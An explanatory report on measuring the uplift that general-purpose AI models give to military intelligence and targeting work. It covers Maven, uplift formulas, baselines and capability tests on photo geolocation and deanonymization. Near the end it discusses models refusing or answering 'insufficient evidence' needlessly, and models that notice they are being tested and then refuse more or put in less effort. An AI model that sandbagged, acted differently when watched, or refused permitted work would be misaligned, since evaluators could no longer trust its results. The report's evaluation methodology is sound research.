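# Measuring How Much General-Purpose AI Models Improve Military Targeting and Intelligence Work

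## What general-purpose models do in intelligence and targeting

General-purpose models, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are AI systems trained on broad data, including web text, books, code and images, so that one model can do many kinds of task. Most are large language models that also read images, and their developers built them for civilian customers. Armed forces and intelligence services now use them too, to search and summarise reports, answer questions about what sensors have picked up, and draft plans. Measuring a model's military uplift means estimating how much more a given user achieves with the model than without it. That requires knowing what the work consists of, which is mostly desk work, and who does it.

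### The work and the people who do it

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means collecting and interpreting information about an adversary. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Doctrine Note 1/23, Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) defines surveillance as systematic observation of places, people or objects, and reconnaissance as a mission to obtain specific information. Intelligence is what analysts conclude from the results. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) separates intelligence from ISR because ISR yields data that people then have to turn into a judgement. British doctrine divides the ISR process into tasking the sensors, collecting, processing raw data into a usable format, exploiting it (working out what it means) and disseminating the result. A model that reads and writes can help with much of this, but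 it cannot add sensor coverage where there is none.

Targeting is choosing what to act against, locating it and matching it to a means of action, which need not be a strike. For example, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* suggests that if an adversary relies on commercial satellite images, a commander might ask another part of government to buy them up. Staff plan for most targets 72 to 96 hours ahead, but some turn up too late for that and may leave only minutes to act. For those, the doctrine sets out six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the first four steps to a 1996 speech in which the Air Force chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything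 moving on the Earth's surface, and says the last two were added later.

Suppose an adversary keeps moving a truck with a rocket launcher on it between hiding places.

1. Find: staff officers have already written down what the commander most wants to know and where the sensors should look. A drone films one of those areas, and an analyst watching the video notices a vehicle of the right shape.
2. Fix: analysts compare the sighting with other sources until they can confirm what the vehicle is and where it is. An officer may have to decide whether to take a second sensor off another job.
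3. Track: sensor operators keep the truck in view. If they lose it, the analysts have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.
4. Target: operations staff check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, with lawyers advising. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, compare the aircraft and other means available, and seek approval for an option. The Air Force notes that this can be the longest step, because there are so many requirements to satisfy.
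5. Engage: the staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order, and a crew carries it out.
6. Assess: analysts study new imagery and judge whether the action had the intended effect. If it did not, they may recommend another attempt.

Almost all intelligence and targeting work consists of watching, comparing, looking things up, checking lists and writing, and there have long been too few people to do it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives two examples. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that staff once spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing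 it. Neither figure comes from a timed study, and both men had reason to stress the problem. The figures do show that a tool could save the most labour in the stages well before anyone makes a decision.

### Two kinds of AI

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to reduce the workload of people watching video. Its first tools were computer-vision systems. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes them as using convolutional neural networks, a type of model suited to images, to recognise and classify objects automatically. Engineers typically train or adjust such a system for a narrow job, using imagery from its own domain. It labels objects in a picture, such as vehicles and buildings, but an analyst cannot ask it why a vehicle matters or whether last week's report mentioned a similar one.

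In an interview that CSIS cites, Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, which are proposed plans for which forces do what and when. He added that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from computer vision systems. The language model therefore often works from labels that another kind of AI has produced instead of directly from sensor data, and a wrong label can carry through into a fluent summary.

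People often confuse general-purpose models with other kinds of AI and credit them with things they do not do. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, started from a published list of potential military uses for ChatGPT that ChatGPT itself had generated, including missile guidance, target recognition and drone flight control. They pointed out that many of these are jobs for AI in general and have little to do with language models. They then asked Microsoft Copilot about each area and tried it on some of the tasks. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well, and could reformat the results without losing the essential points. In logistics, they could not tell whether a language model would add anything substantial to the inventory software that armed forces already have. They concluded that summarising and generating text are the uses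 that follow directly from what these models are.

The Copilot they tested ran on GPT-4 Turbo, with training data that stopped in October 2023, so their doubts about poor reasoning are dated. The distinction between kinds of AI holds up better, though it is becoming less clear now that general-purpose models can read images themselves. Evaluators should find out which component of the system under study did which part of the job, since they can't tell from the product's name.

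### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for AI-assisted intelligence and targeting. Google was an early partner in Project Maven but left in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources, took over as the main industrial partner and built the platform. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users, and CSIS extrapolates to roughly 80,000 in 2026 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that wider licensing took effect on October 1, 2026. NATO allies also use the platform.

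Maven's interface is a map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone imagery, and a person checks the labels. The user can then select an object to see which forces could act against it, ranked by a recommendation algorithm. Orders and follow-up imagery pass through the same interface. This account comes from CSIS, which does not mention a language model in any of these steps.

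Language models enter through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects Maven's data to whichever model Palantir has made available. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that names several tools:

- Maven Threads lets users question and analyse documents that they upload.
- Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to the organisation's own information and tools.
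- Maven Logic lets staff who do not write code build and test functions that run on a language model.
- Machine-Assisted Disclosure, which handles requests to share intelligence with allies, includes a policy library that a language model helps to search.

A Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes how the layers work together. An outside AI system detects objects, Maven imports the detections, and an AIP assistant answers questions about them in ordinary language. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst also asks for courses of action and sends one forward, but Palantir presented this as an illustration of planned capabilities. Both are the vendor's accounts of what the tools are for. CSIS adds that the platform can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it offers no test of whether rigour is maintained.

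Claude, a family of models made by the US company Anthropic, came to supply the language layer largely because of security rules. Commercial AIP customers choose from a catalogue of models, but Maven runs on classified networks, where few models were available. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there. Palantir announced the partnership in November 2024, and a Pentagon contract followed in July 2025. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) put the contract's value at up to $200 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only model authorised for classified settings until early 2026. Its role was clerical. Scientific American wrote that Claude "summarizes information for the Department of Defense, but it can't pull a trigger."

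The arrangement broke down in February 2026. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, designated the company a supply chain risk. In September, a federal appeals court declined to overturn the ban (AFP, 2026, *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic*). By then, all the Maven work had already left Claude, which the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters had happened "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and application developers choose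 among them.

This episode is useful for measurement because the language model changed while the platform and data stayed the same. Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the replacement had no operational impact. Some loss might have been expected, since an unnamed official had told Axios in February that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT versions much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. These remarks come from interested parties, and user preference is a weak guide to performance. Even if Sankar is right, his remark concerns marginal uplift, the advantage of one model over the next best one available, and not what a staff would lose with no language model at all.

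The software around a model also affects how useful it is. One US official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the Pentagon's GenAI.mil chatbot service to an inbox. That is one person's guess about office tasks, but a gap close to that size would be much larger than most differences between leading models.

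### Why measurement came late

When developers and governments began testing models for dangerous capabilities, they concentrated on whether a model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or attack computer systems. Testers typically imagine an unauthorised user, often with little skill, who gains an ability that only experts had. A military analyst, by contrast, is an authorised user with expert colleagues and classified data. Measuring how much a model helps an analyst probably seemed like a job for procurement offices, and outsiders had no access to the work anyway.

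*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the focus on CBRN weapons drew attention away from military uses already under way, in particular ISTAR (ISR plus target acquisition). It criticizes the policies that came out of this focus. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model of the time reached the general threshold, so a model could assist with targeting without having to be reported. The paper also criticizes proposals to keep model weights secret, because attackers can extract training data, and even copy a model's behaviour, through ordinary queries.

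Their second argument concerns personal data. Developers train commercial models on information about civilians that they scrape from the web or buy from brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues regarded this as a link between commercial data and target lists that an adversary could exploit as easily as the Pentagon, and they found no reliable way to remove such data from a trained model. They also warned that outsiders could plant corrupt examples in web-scale training data, and that nobody can trace the full supply chain of a commercial model as military security normally requires. They therefore proposed keeping personal data out of training and insulating military systems from commercial models. Armed forces might build their own models, though they conceded that these would still make errors and leak training data.

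The paper was right early on that general-purpose models had military uses, and Palantir announced its Claude partnership the same year. But its claims were stronger than its evidence at the time. The most serious cases it cites, the Israeli systems Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, are not general-purpose models, as the paper acknowledges, and several of its other examples are sales pitches. It also includes no experiment testing whether personal data inside a commercial model makes anyone better at finding people. The Pentagon has since moved away from the separation between military and commercial models that the paper favors, and now buys from several commercial developers at once.

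Whether separation would be wise depends on how much a commercial model adds to what vision systems and a shared map already provide, which the paper does not estimate. The more it adds, the more an army gives up by doing without it, and the more serious the worry about proliferation, because an adversary that downloads such a model also gains more. The answer may also differ between users. The Belfer Center argues that general-purpose models lower the cost of entry for smaller states, which can license a model they could never afford to train, and such states have no Maven to fall back on.

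Public figures for Maven, including the claim that about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than two thousand, mostly describe the whole platform and don't isolate what the general-purpose model adds to the merged data, object detection and ranking algorithm. Some of the gain needs no AI. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, and merging them would have saved time without any model.

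## Specifying the user, the task, the baseline and the outcome

Public versions of the claim that Maven let a small team match a far larger cell leave out most of what anyone would need to check it: what the team had to produce, how fast, how good the work was, and what tools the larger cell had. The claim "this model helps militaries" is even vaguer. To make it testable, an evaluator has to name a user, a task, a time limit, a baseline and an outcome, because changing any one of them can change the answer.

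*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways. The research organisation RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute uses it for studies of how bad actors might do harm with AI. OpenAI has used it for the improvement between one model version and the next, with no human in the comparison. The paper also points out that "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas a "treatment effect", the usual term in experiments, can be zero or negative. For military work it is safer to define uplift so that it can be negative too, since a model can slow analysts down or mislead them.

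### The formula

For a stated user, task and time limit, uplift is the expected outcome with the model minus the expected outcome with the baseline:

$$U = E[Y \mid M, u, k, t] - E[Y \mid B, u, k, t]$$

- $Y$ is the outcome, such as the number of leads that a team clears in a day.
- $E$ is the expected value, meaning the average over many days and many teams of the same kind. The vertical bar means "given".
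- $M$ means that the user works with the model under assessment, in a stated version and with stated tools connected to it.
- $B$ means that the user works with the baseline instead.
- $u$, $k$ and $t$ are the user, the task and the time limit. They have to be the same in both terms, or the difference will include the effect of, say, better analysts. Random assignment is the usual way to make the two groups comparable.

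If the baseline $B$ contains no general-purpose model, $U$ is the total uplift. If $B$ contains the best model or tool that the user could get anyway, $U$ is the marginal uplift. People often confuse these two quantities.

A test of a model working alone has no user, so it measures neither how well people perform with the model nor how well they perform without it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which tested models on tasks such as working out where a photograph was taken, acknowledges that it does "not measure uplift directly". A high score with the model also does not guarantee a large improvement over the score without it. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write attack plans with and without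 a model and asked specialists to grade them. On one measure, the model's instructions reached expert level across the domains, yet the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

### Who the user is

Gupta and colleagues defined "non-expert" explicitly. Their chemistry participants, for example, needed to have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could have no more than a partly completed chemistry degree or equivalent experience. An evaluator of military uplift can similarly set minimum and maximum levels for years of service, training and experience with AI. The description should also cover the data and colleagues available to the user, because these differ greatly between the four kinds of user that matter most.

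An individual works alone with public data and a computer. Anthropic argues that cost protects many people from being found more than secrecy does, because revealing data is online or for sale but the analyst hours needed to search and compare it are expensive. If a model does this work cheaply, an individual may attempt searches that were previously impractical. A small armed group can also divide the work and act on the results. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) draw the same distinction. They expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and infrastructure and use the information in operations.

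A middle power has sensors and classified data, but probably too few trained analysts and often no equivalent of Maven. It might see a large percentage gain and have plenty of data to apply it to. A major power starts with far more of all these, so its percentage gain is likely to be smaller. Chan and colleagues make the same prediction about state biology programmes, but add that modest gains could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines them with specialists, proprietary data and advanced infrastructure. Intelligence services may also hold data they have never had enough staff to examine.

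Suppose a model lets an individual clear 10 leads a day instead of 1, and lets each of a major power's 500 teams clear 105 instead of 100. The individual's output grows tenfold and the major power's by 5 percent, but the major power clears 2,500 more leads a day and the individual 9 more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. The relative increase is still worth reporting because it can reveal a user who has become capable of something for the first time and whom nobody has planned for.

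The least skilled users do not necessarily gain the most, even in relative terms. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A junior intelligence analyst may likewise gain more than someone with no training, but this is an open question, and answering it requires testing more than one kind of user.

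### What the user has to do, and what counts as better

A task description needs to specify whether the user starts from scratch or from existing work. Gupta and colleagues separated "generative" uplift, where the model helps create a plan from scratch, from "revisionist" uplift, where it helps improve an existing one. One group planned without the model and revised with it the next day, while another had the model from the start. Intelligence staff do both kinds of work, and a model that drafts a good assessment may be poor at finding flaws in someone else's.

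The time limit matters as much, because a tool that saves two hours of reading might determine whether a team meets a deadline tonight but make no difference to a plan due later in the week.

A model can improve the work in at least four ways: speed, scale, quality and cost. Speed is the time each item takes. Scale is the number of items, places or people a staff can handle in a given time. The two usually rise together, but if one officer has to approve every lead and can manage only 50 a day, analysts who produce more than that will only lengthen the queue. Quality is how accurate and complete the work is, which evaluators can judge against known answers or with graders who do not know who had the model. Cost is the money and labour needed for the same output. A team that still clears 40 leads a day but needs four analysts instead of eight has greatly reduced its cost without increasing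 its scale.

The price of a licence is only part of the cost. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) lists what converting a civilian model to military use requires: research for particular applications, combination with military hardware, testing in a military setting, and work to make the model compatible with existing systems. An army that has a shared data platform has already paid for some of this work. A small group using a chatbot on a laptop may not need most of it.

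*Principles and Guidelines* warns against measures that a model can improve without making people any better at the underlying work. Speed can be one of these, though it is tempting as the main outcome because it is easy to record. The paper also warns against graders rewarding fluent or wordy answers. Evaluators should therefore choose the main outcome before the test and report the others beside it. A single combined score would hide trade-offs between outcomes, such as producing twice as many leads with half the accuracy.

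### A worked example

A hypothetical cell of analysts checks each new tip against the records it has and either passes the tip on or closes it. In a day, the cell gets through 40 tips unaided, 100 with the best open-weight model and 120 with a closed frontier model (a leading model whose developer keeps the weights private). The numbers are invented, and accuracy is assumed to be the same in all three cases.

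| Comparison | Difference in leads a day | Who needs the number |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model against no model | 120 − 40 = 80 (total uplift) | A commander deciding whether to adopt AI at all, or estimating how much an adversary gained by adopting it |
| Open-weight model against no model | 100 − 40 = 60 | A defender planning for adversaries that no developer can cut off |
| Closed model against open-weight model | 120 − 100 = 20 (marginal uplift) | A buyer deciding whether the closed model is worth its price, or a developer or government deciding whether to withhold it |

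A hostile cell that the developer refused could still clear 100, so the benefit of refusing it is 20, while the value of AI to the cell is 80. A developer that confused the two figures would overstate the benefit of refusal fourfold, and a general who did so would understate the value of AI to the cell by the same factor.

The figure of 20 depends on what the cell would do without the closed model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the related question of whether a company can relax its safeguards without adding risk once a rival offers a similar model with weaker ones. Its conditions include that bad actors know about the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. If half of all such cells would never find or install the open-weight model, the average without the closed model is 70 and the marginal uplift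 is 50. If a cell with both models could clear 130, the closed model adds 30 to what the cell could clear with the open one alone.

Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that Anthropic had seen actors move to open models when its safeguards or bans caused too much friction. Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models. This supports including an open-weight model in the baseline for a determined state, though it doesn't show how much performance Mali lost by switching.

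### Where the marginal-risk idea came from

Counting only what a model adds became prominent in the debate of 2023–24 over whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) assessed the risks and benefits of doing so, and described how people might misuse such models for disinformation, scams and attacks on infrastructure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a Stanford policy brief that urged people to judge open models relative to closed models or existing technology.

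Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed this into a six-step assessment. The assessor identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the existing defences; presents evidence of added risk; considers how easily society could defend against it; and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found no evidence of marginal risk in four, including the cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues. Those four studies did not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues noted that this did not make them flawed.

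None of the seven dealt with military intelligence or targeting. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* complained that people argued about open models in terms of national security without assessing the effects on the defence industry. It suggested that the Pentagon might benefit from models that it could run on its own machines and that several vendors could maintain. The formula above applies whichever side the user is on. Because 60 leads a day are a benefit in a friendly cell but a risk in a hostile one, a decision about releasing weights to everyone needs an estimate for both.

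In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted the marginal approach in its report on open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded all three baselines: the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and the risk from weights already released. The agency acknowledged that research on released models supplies a baseline but gives little warning about the next model. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

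### Baselines that move

The best alternative changes quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public models on a general capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Anthropic's targeting tests, published in September, used the older Kimi K3, so their open-weight baseline was out of date within eight weeks.

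The gap also varies with the task and with the way people measure it:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of a closed model from December 2025. In cybersecurity, it was similar to one from February 2026.
- The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, found open-weight models four to five months behind on narrow cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests.
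- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the newer GLM-5.3 further back than that, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.
- In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K3's median error in locating photographs was 385 km, against 37 km for the best Claude model. For locating people from their posts, it was 26.4 km against 20.1 km.

Evaluators therefore cannot infer the marginal uplift for a targeting task from a general index or a cyber test. They have to run the alternative model on the task itself and put as much effort into its prompts and tools as they did for the model being evaluated.

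A more serious objection to moving baselines is that they can hide growing danger. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a baseline fixed before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and warned that with the later one, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

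Suppose a government permits any open-weight release that adds fewer than 15 leads a day to what the best existing one allows. If six releases in a row each add 10, the government permits all six, and the invented cell goes from 40 leads a day to 100. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with earlier open releases a "slippery slope", because developers can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall published weights. NTIA had also cautioned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

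The baseline can also mislead in the other direction. If a new open-weight model lets the cell clear 115 leads, the closed model's marginal uplift drops from 20 to 5. The closed model is as capable as before, since the cell still clears 120 leads with it, but withholding it now achieves very little.

This is a good argument against relying on marginal uplift alone, but evaluators still need to measure it. They should compare a model with the current alternative when estimating what a refusal or a ban would achieve. To assess how dangerous the world has become, they need a baseline from a fixed date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that mature safety-critical industries generally judge systems against set criteria and a stable baseline. Evaluators of military uplift should report both results, with the date and contents of each baseline.

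A baseline without AI is getting harder to build. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that search engines now include AI, so an "internet only" group may be getting help from a model. Evaluators can switch those features off or supply a fixed set of documents. If they can't run an experiment, they can estimate the baseline from records, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does with historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. Old records are an imperfect baseline because staffing and sensors will have changed along with the software.

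### A specification form

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, and it proposes explicit triggers for retesting after release. An evaluator should complete the form below, which covers both points, before collecting any results. The entries shown are for the invented cell.

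| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to license the closed model for this cell |
| User | Eight analysts with two to five years' experience and a week's training on each model |
| Task and starting point | Check new tips against supplied records, then pass on or close each one; no earlier draft |
| Time limit | One eight-hour shift |
| Model | Name, version, settings and connected tools |
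| Baseline without a model | Same records and software, with AI search features off |
| Best alternative | Strongest open-weight model on the test date, with the same tools and equal effort on prompts |
| Main outcome | Leads cleared correctly per shift, graded by people who do not know which tools the analysts used |
| Other outcomes | Minutes per lead, types of error, and full cost including integration and training |
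| Result that would change the decision | At least 15 more correct leads per shift than with the best alternative |
| Users and tasks not covered | Individuals without these records; decisions needed within minutes |
| When to test again | When a new open-weight model beats the alternative on a sample of the task, or after six months |

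## Testing models without human users

Most of the public evidence comes from capability evaluations, in which a model works through tasks by itself and the evaluator scores its answers. These evaluations are cheaper than human trials, which require recruiting analysts. An evaluator can give each new model the same thousands of questions, and a model that does badly even with a lot of help is a poor candidate for an expensive human trial.

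The evaluator has to choose a task with a known answer, stop the model from recalling the answer or looking it up, get the model's best performance, find a human comparison, and score the results. Anthropic's evaluations of September 2026 are the fullest public example for targeting. The company had already caught people misusing Claude for surveillance and weapons work, and wanted to track the abilities involved. It tested four of its own models (Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two Chinese open-weight models (Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2). The tasks covered the "find" and "fix" steps of the kill chain, and writing software for simulated drones.

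### Choosing a task with a known answer

Real intelligence work rarely comes with known correct answers. An evaluator can invent data and so control the answers, or take real labelled data and hide the labels from the model.

Anthropic used invented data to test how well models link accounts, which means working out which online profiles belong to the same person. A model wrote WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook posts for fictional people around protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The 200 tasks (68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard) differed in the number of accounts and how much evidence connected them. The tested models also had to sort the people into targets of interest, close associates and bystanders. Because the data is invented, the evaluator knows every true link and doesn't expose real people. However, the posts were repetitive and unnatural, and a model may easily spot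 clues that another model planted. Anthropic treats the results as a guide to differences between models, not to how well they would do on real accounts.

To test how well models locate photographs, Anthropic used 6,000 Flickr pictures spread across the continents and hid their location tags. It first removed images that nobody could place, such as close-ups and drawings. An analyst's collection would include many such images, so accuracy on it would be lower than in the test.

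The third task was to locate people from what they write. Anthropic gave the models one week of posts from each of 1,697 users in a collection of tweets from 2010 and asked where each user lived. It defined "home" as the centre of the small cluster of points from which a user sent the largest share of messages. These home locations are therefore estimates, so small differences in the models' error are hard to interpret.

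Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at Anthropic, tested account linking on real people in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. To avoid unmasking anyone who wanted to stay anonymous, they chose users of the forum Hacker News who openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and checked whether a model could restore the link. The model identified 226 of 338 people correctly and named the wrong person 25 times. In a separate test of matching users between the two sites, with each method set so that 99 percent of its proposed matches were right, the one using language models found 45.1 percent of the true matches, against 0.1 percent for an adaptation of older techniques.

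Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that because these users had not tried to hide, the share found is probably higher than it would be for people who do. Their result still makes it hard to dismiss Anthropic's scores as a product of artificial data. Their study also includes a comparison with earlier tools, which Anthropic's test lacks.

### Preventing recall and cheating

A model that saw the answers during training can score well and still do badly on new material. Both the Flickr photographs and the tweets had been public for years. Anthropic ran a second photograph test on images newer than the models' training data and reported a similar distribution of results. *From Pixels to Places* (Deng, Zhou and Jia, 2025) included a private collection of unseen images in its test of photo location.

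For the tweets, Anthropic gave each model the pseudonyms of 185 users without their posts and asked where the users lived. The median errors were 800 to 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York City, so the models had not memorised which pseudonym went with which place. However, a model could still recognise the wording of a tweet and associate it with a city, which this check would not detect.

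The models also had a search tool for this task, which they could have used to cheat. A monitor blocked any query that contained a pseudonym or a run of words copied from a post, and the logs showed no attempts to retrieve the dataset.

Another useful check is to ask the same questions without the evidence. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models decades of raw satellite data on 56 sites and asked 238 questions about how the land had changed. They then repeated the questions with only the site's coordinates. The subject is civilian, but the method can also be used for military work. On questions about what was on the ground, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 65.8 percent correctly with only the coordinates and 80.8 percent with the data. Four of the twelve models did better on these questions without the data. Most of a good score can therefore come from general knowledge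 of a region, which is little help to an analyst who needs to know what changed last week.

### Drawing out the best performance

Elicitation is the effort that goes into finding the prompts, tools and settings that get a model's best performance. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) gives a small-scale example. It tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol counted buildings and other features in images from before and after disasters. The researchers compared three ways of prompting Claude on a separate set of images, and simply asking for the count worked best. They also tried GPT at three levels of reasoning effort, and the lowest gave the smallest errors for damaged and destroyed buildings. More reasoning effort does not always help, so evaluators have to test different levels. However, the researchers used Claude's best prompt for both models, and GPT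 might have done better with a different one.

A similar problem affects Anthropic's comparison with open-weight models. When locating people from their posts, the Claude models used the search tool for more than 99 percent of users, GLM 5.2 for 87 percent and Kimi K3 for 57 percent. A different prompt might have made Kimi search every time and narrowed its gap with the Claude models. Anthropic also restricted the searches to protect privacy, and suspects that lifting the restrictions would improve all the models and might widen the gap. The published scores don't show which effect is larger.

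Models can also score below their ability when they decline to answer unnecessarily. Three of the GPT models in Zhang and colleagues' test answered "insufficient evidence" in 46 to 67 percent of their runs on one group of recognition questions, mostly without opening an image. When they did answer, they were right 85 to 98 percent of the time. A user who told them to keep trying might have got many more correct answers than the test did.

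Models may also refuse to answer military questions. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of whether models' military decisions comply with legal constraints, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10.3 percent of the questions and scored 85.0 percent on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 percent and scored 92.0 percent on the rest. If refusals count as failures, the scores fall to about 76 and 85 percent. Evaluators should report both scores for each model, because the lower one describes the model as released and the higher one is closer to what a user could get if its safeguards failed.

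A harder problem is that a model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with a real user. It might refuse more often or put in less work, which would lead the evaluator to underestimate a dangerous ability. The repetitive posts by Anthropic's fictional protesters provide plenty of such signs, but the company reports no check for this problem. An evaluator can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can adjust its behaviour without writing any. It also helps to run the same task in two versions, one that reads like an exam and one that reads like an ordinary office request. A large difference in scores would be a reason to distrust the exam version.

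Evaluators often treat a model's score as a lower bound on its ability, because the test may not have drawn out everything the model can do. That bound applies only to the tested task. A model can easily score higher on clean or artificial data than it would on a real analyst's files.

### Finding a human comparison

For account linking, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's speed with an estimate of how long an analyst would take to read the same material. The median task contained about 37,000 words, which would take around 2.5 hours to read and much longer to analyse. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on average to produce a complete assessment of a task that size.

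This test cannot show whether the model makes an analyst 14 times faster, because no analyst did the task and somebody would have to check the model's work. It also gives no human accuracy to compare with the model's. If checking took an hour, the total would be 71 minutes, about half the time needed for reading alone. If checking meant reading everything again, the model would save only the time for analysis. But an analyst with far too much material might accept a rough first sort that nobody checks in full, and then the saving could be very large.

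Anthropic compared the models' results on the Flickr photographs with those of people playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Street View image. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) had reported 458 matches between a purpose-built location model and human players. According to Anthropic, the median error was 151 km for the top 0.01 percent of players, 174 km for the division below and 1,714 km for the much weaker Gold Division. Mythos Preview's median error on the Flickr photographs was 37.0 km. Anthropic concluded that the best models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs.

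This comparison is weak, and its faults bias the result in different directions. The players could look around inside the scene, while the models had a single still picture. When Haas and colleagues gave their own system four views instead of one, its median error fell from 131.1 km to 60.8 km. But GeoGuessr makes each round harder than the last, which increases the players' errors. The pictures also differed, since Street View is limited to roads and Flickr is not. Finally, a champion at a game is a poor stand-in for an analyst, who can run a reverse image search or ask a colleague who has lived in the country.

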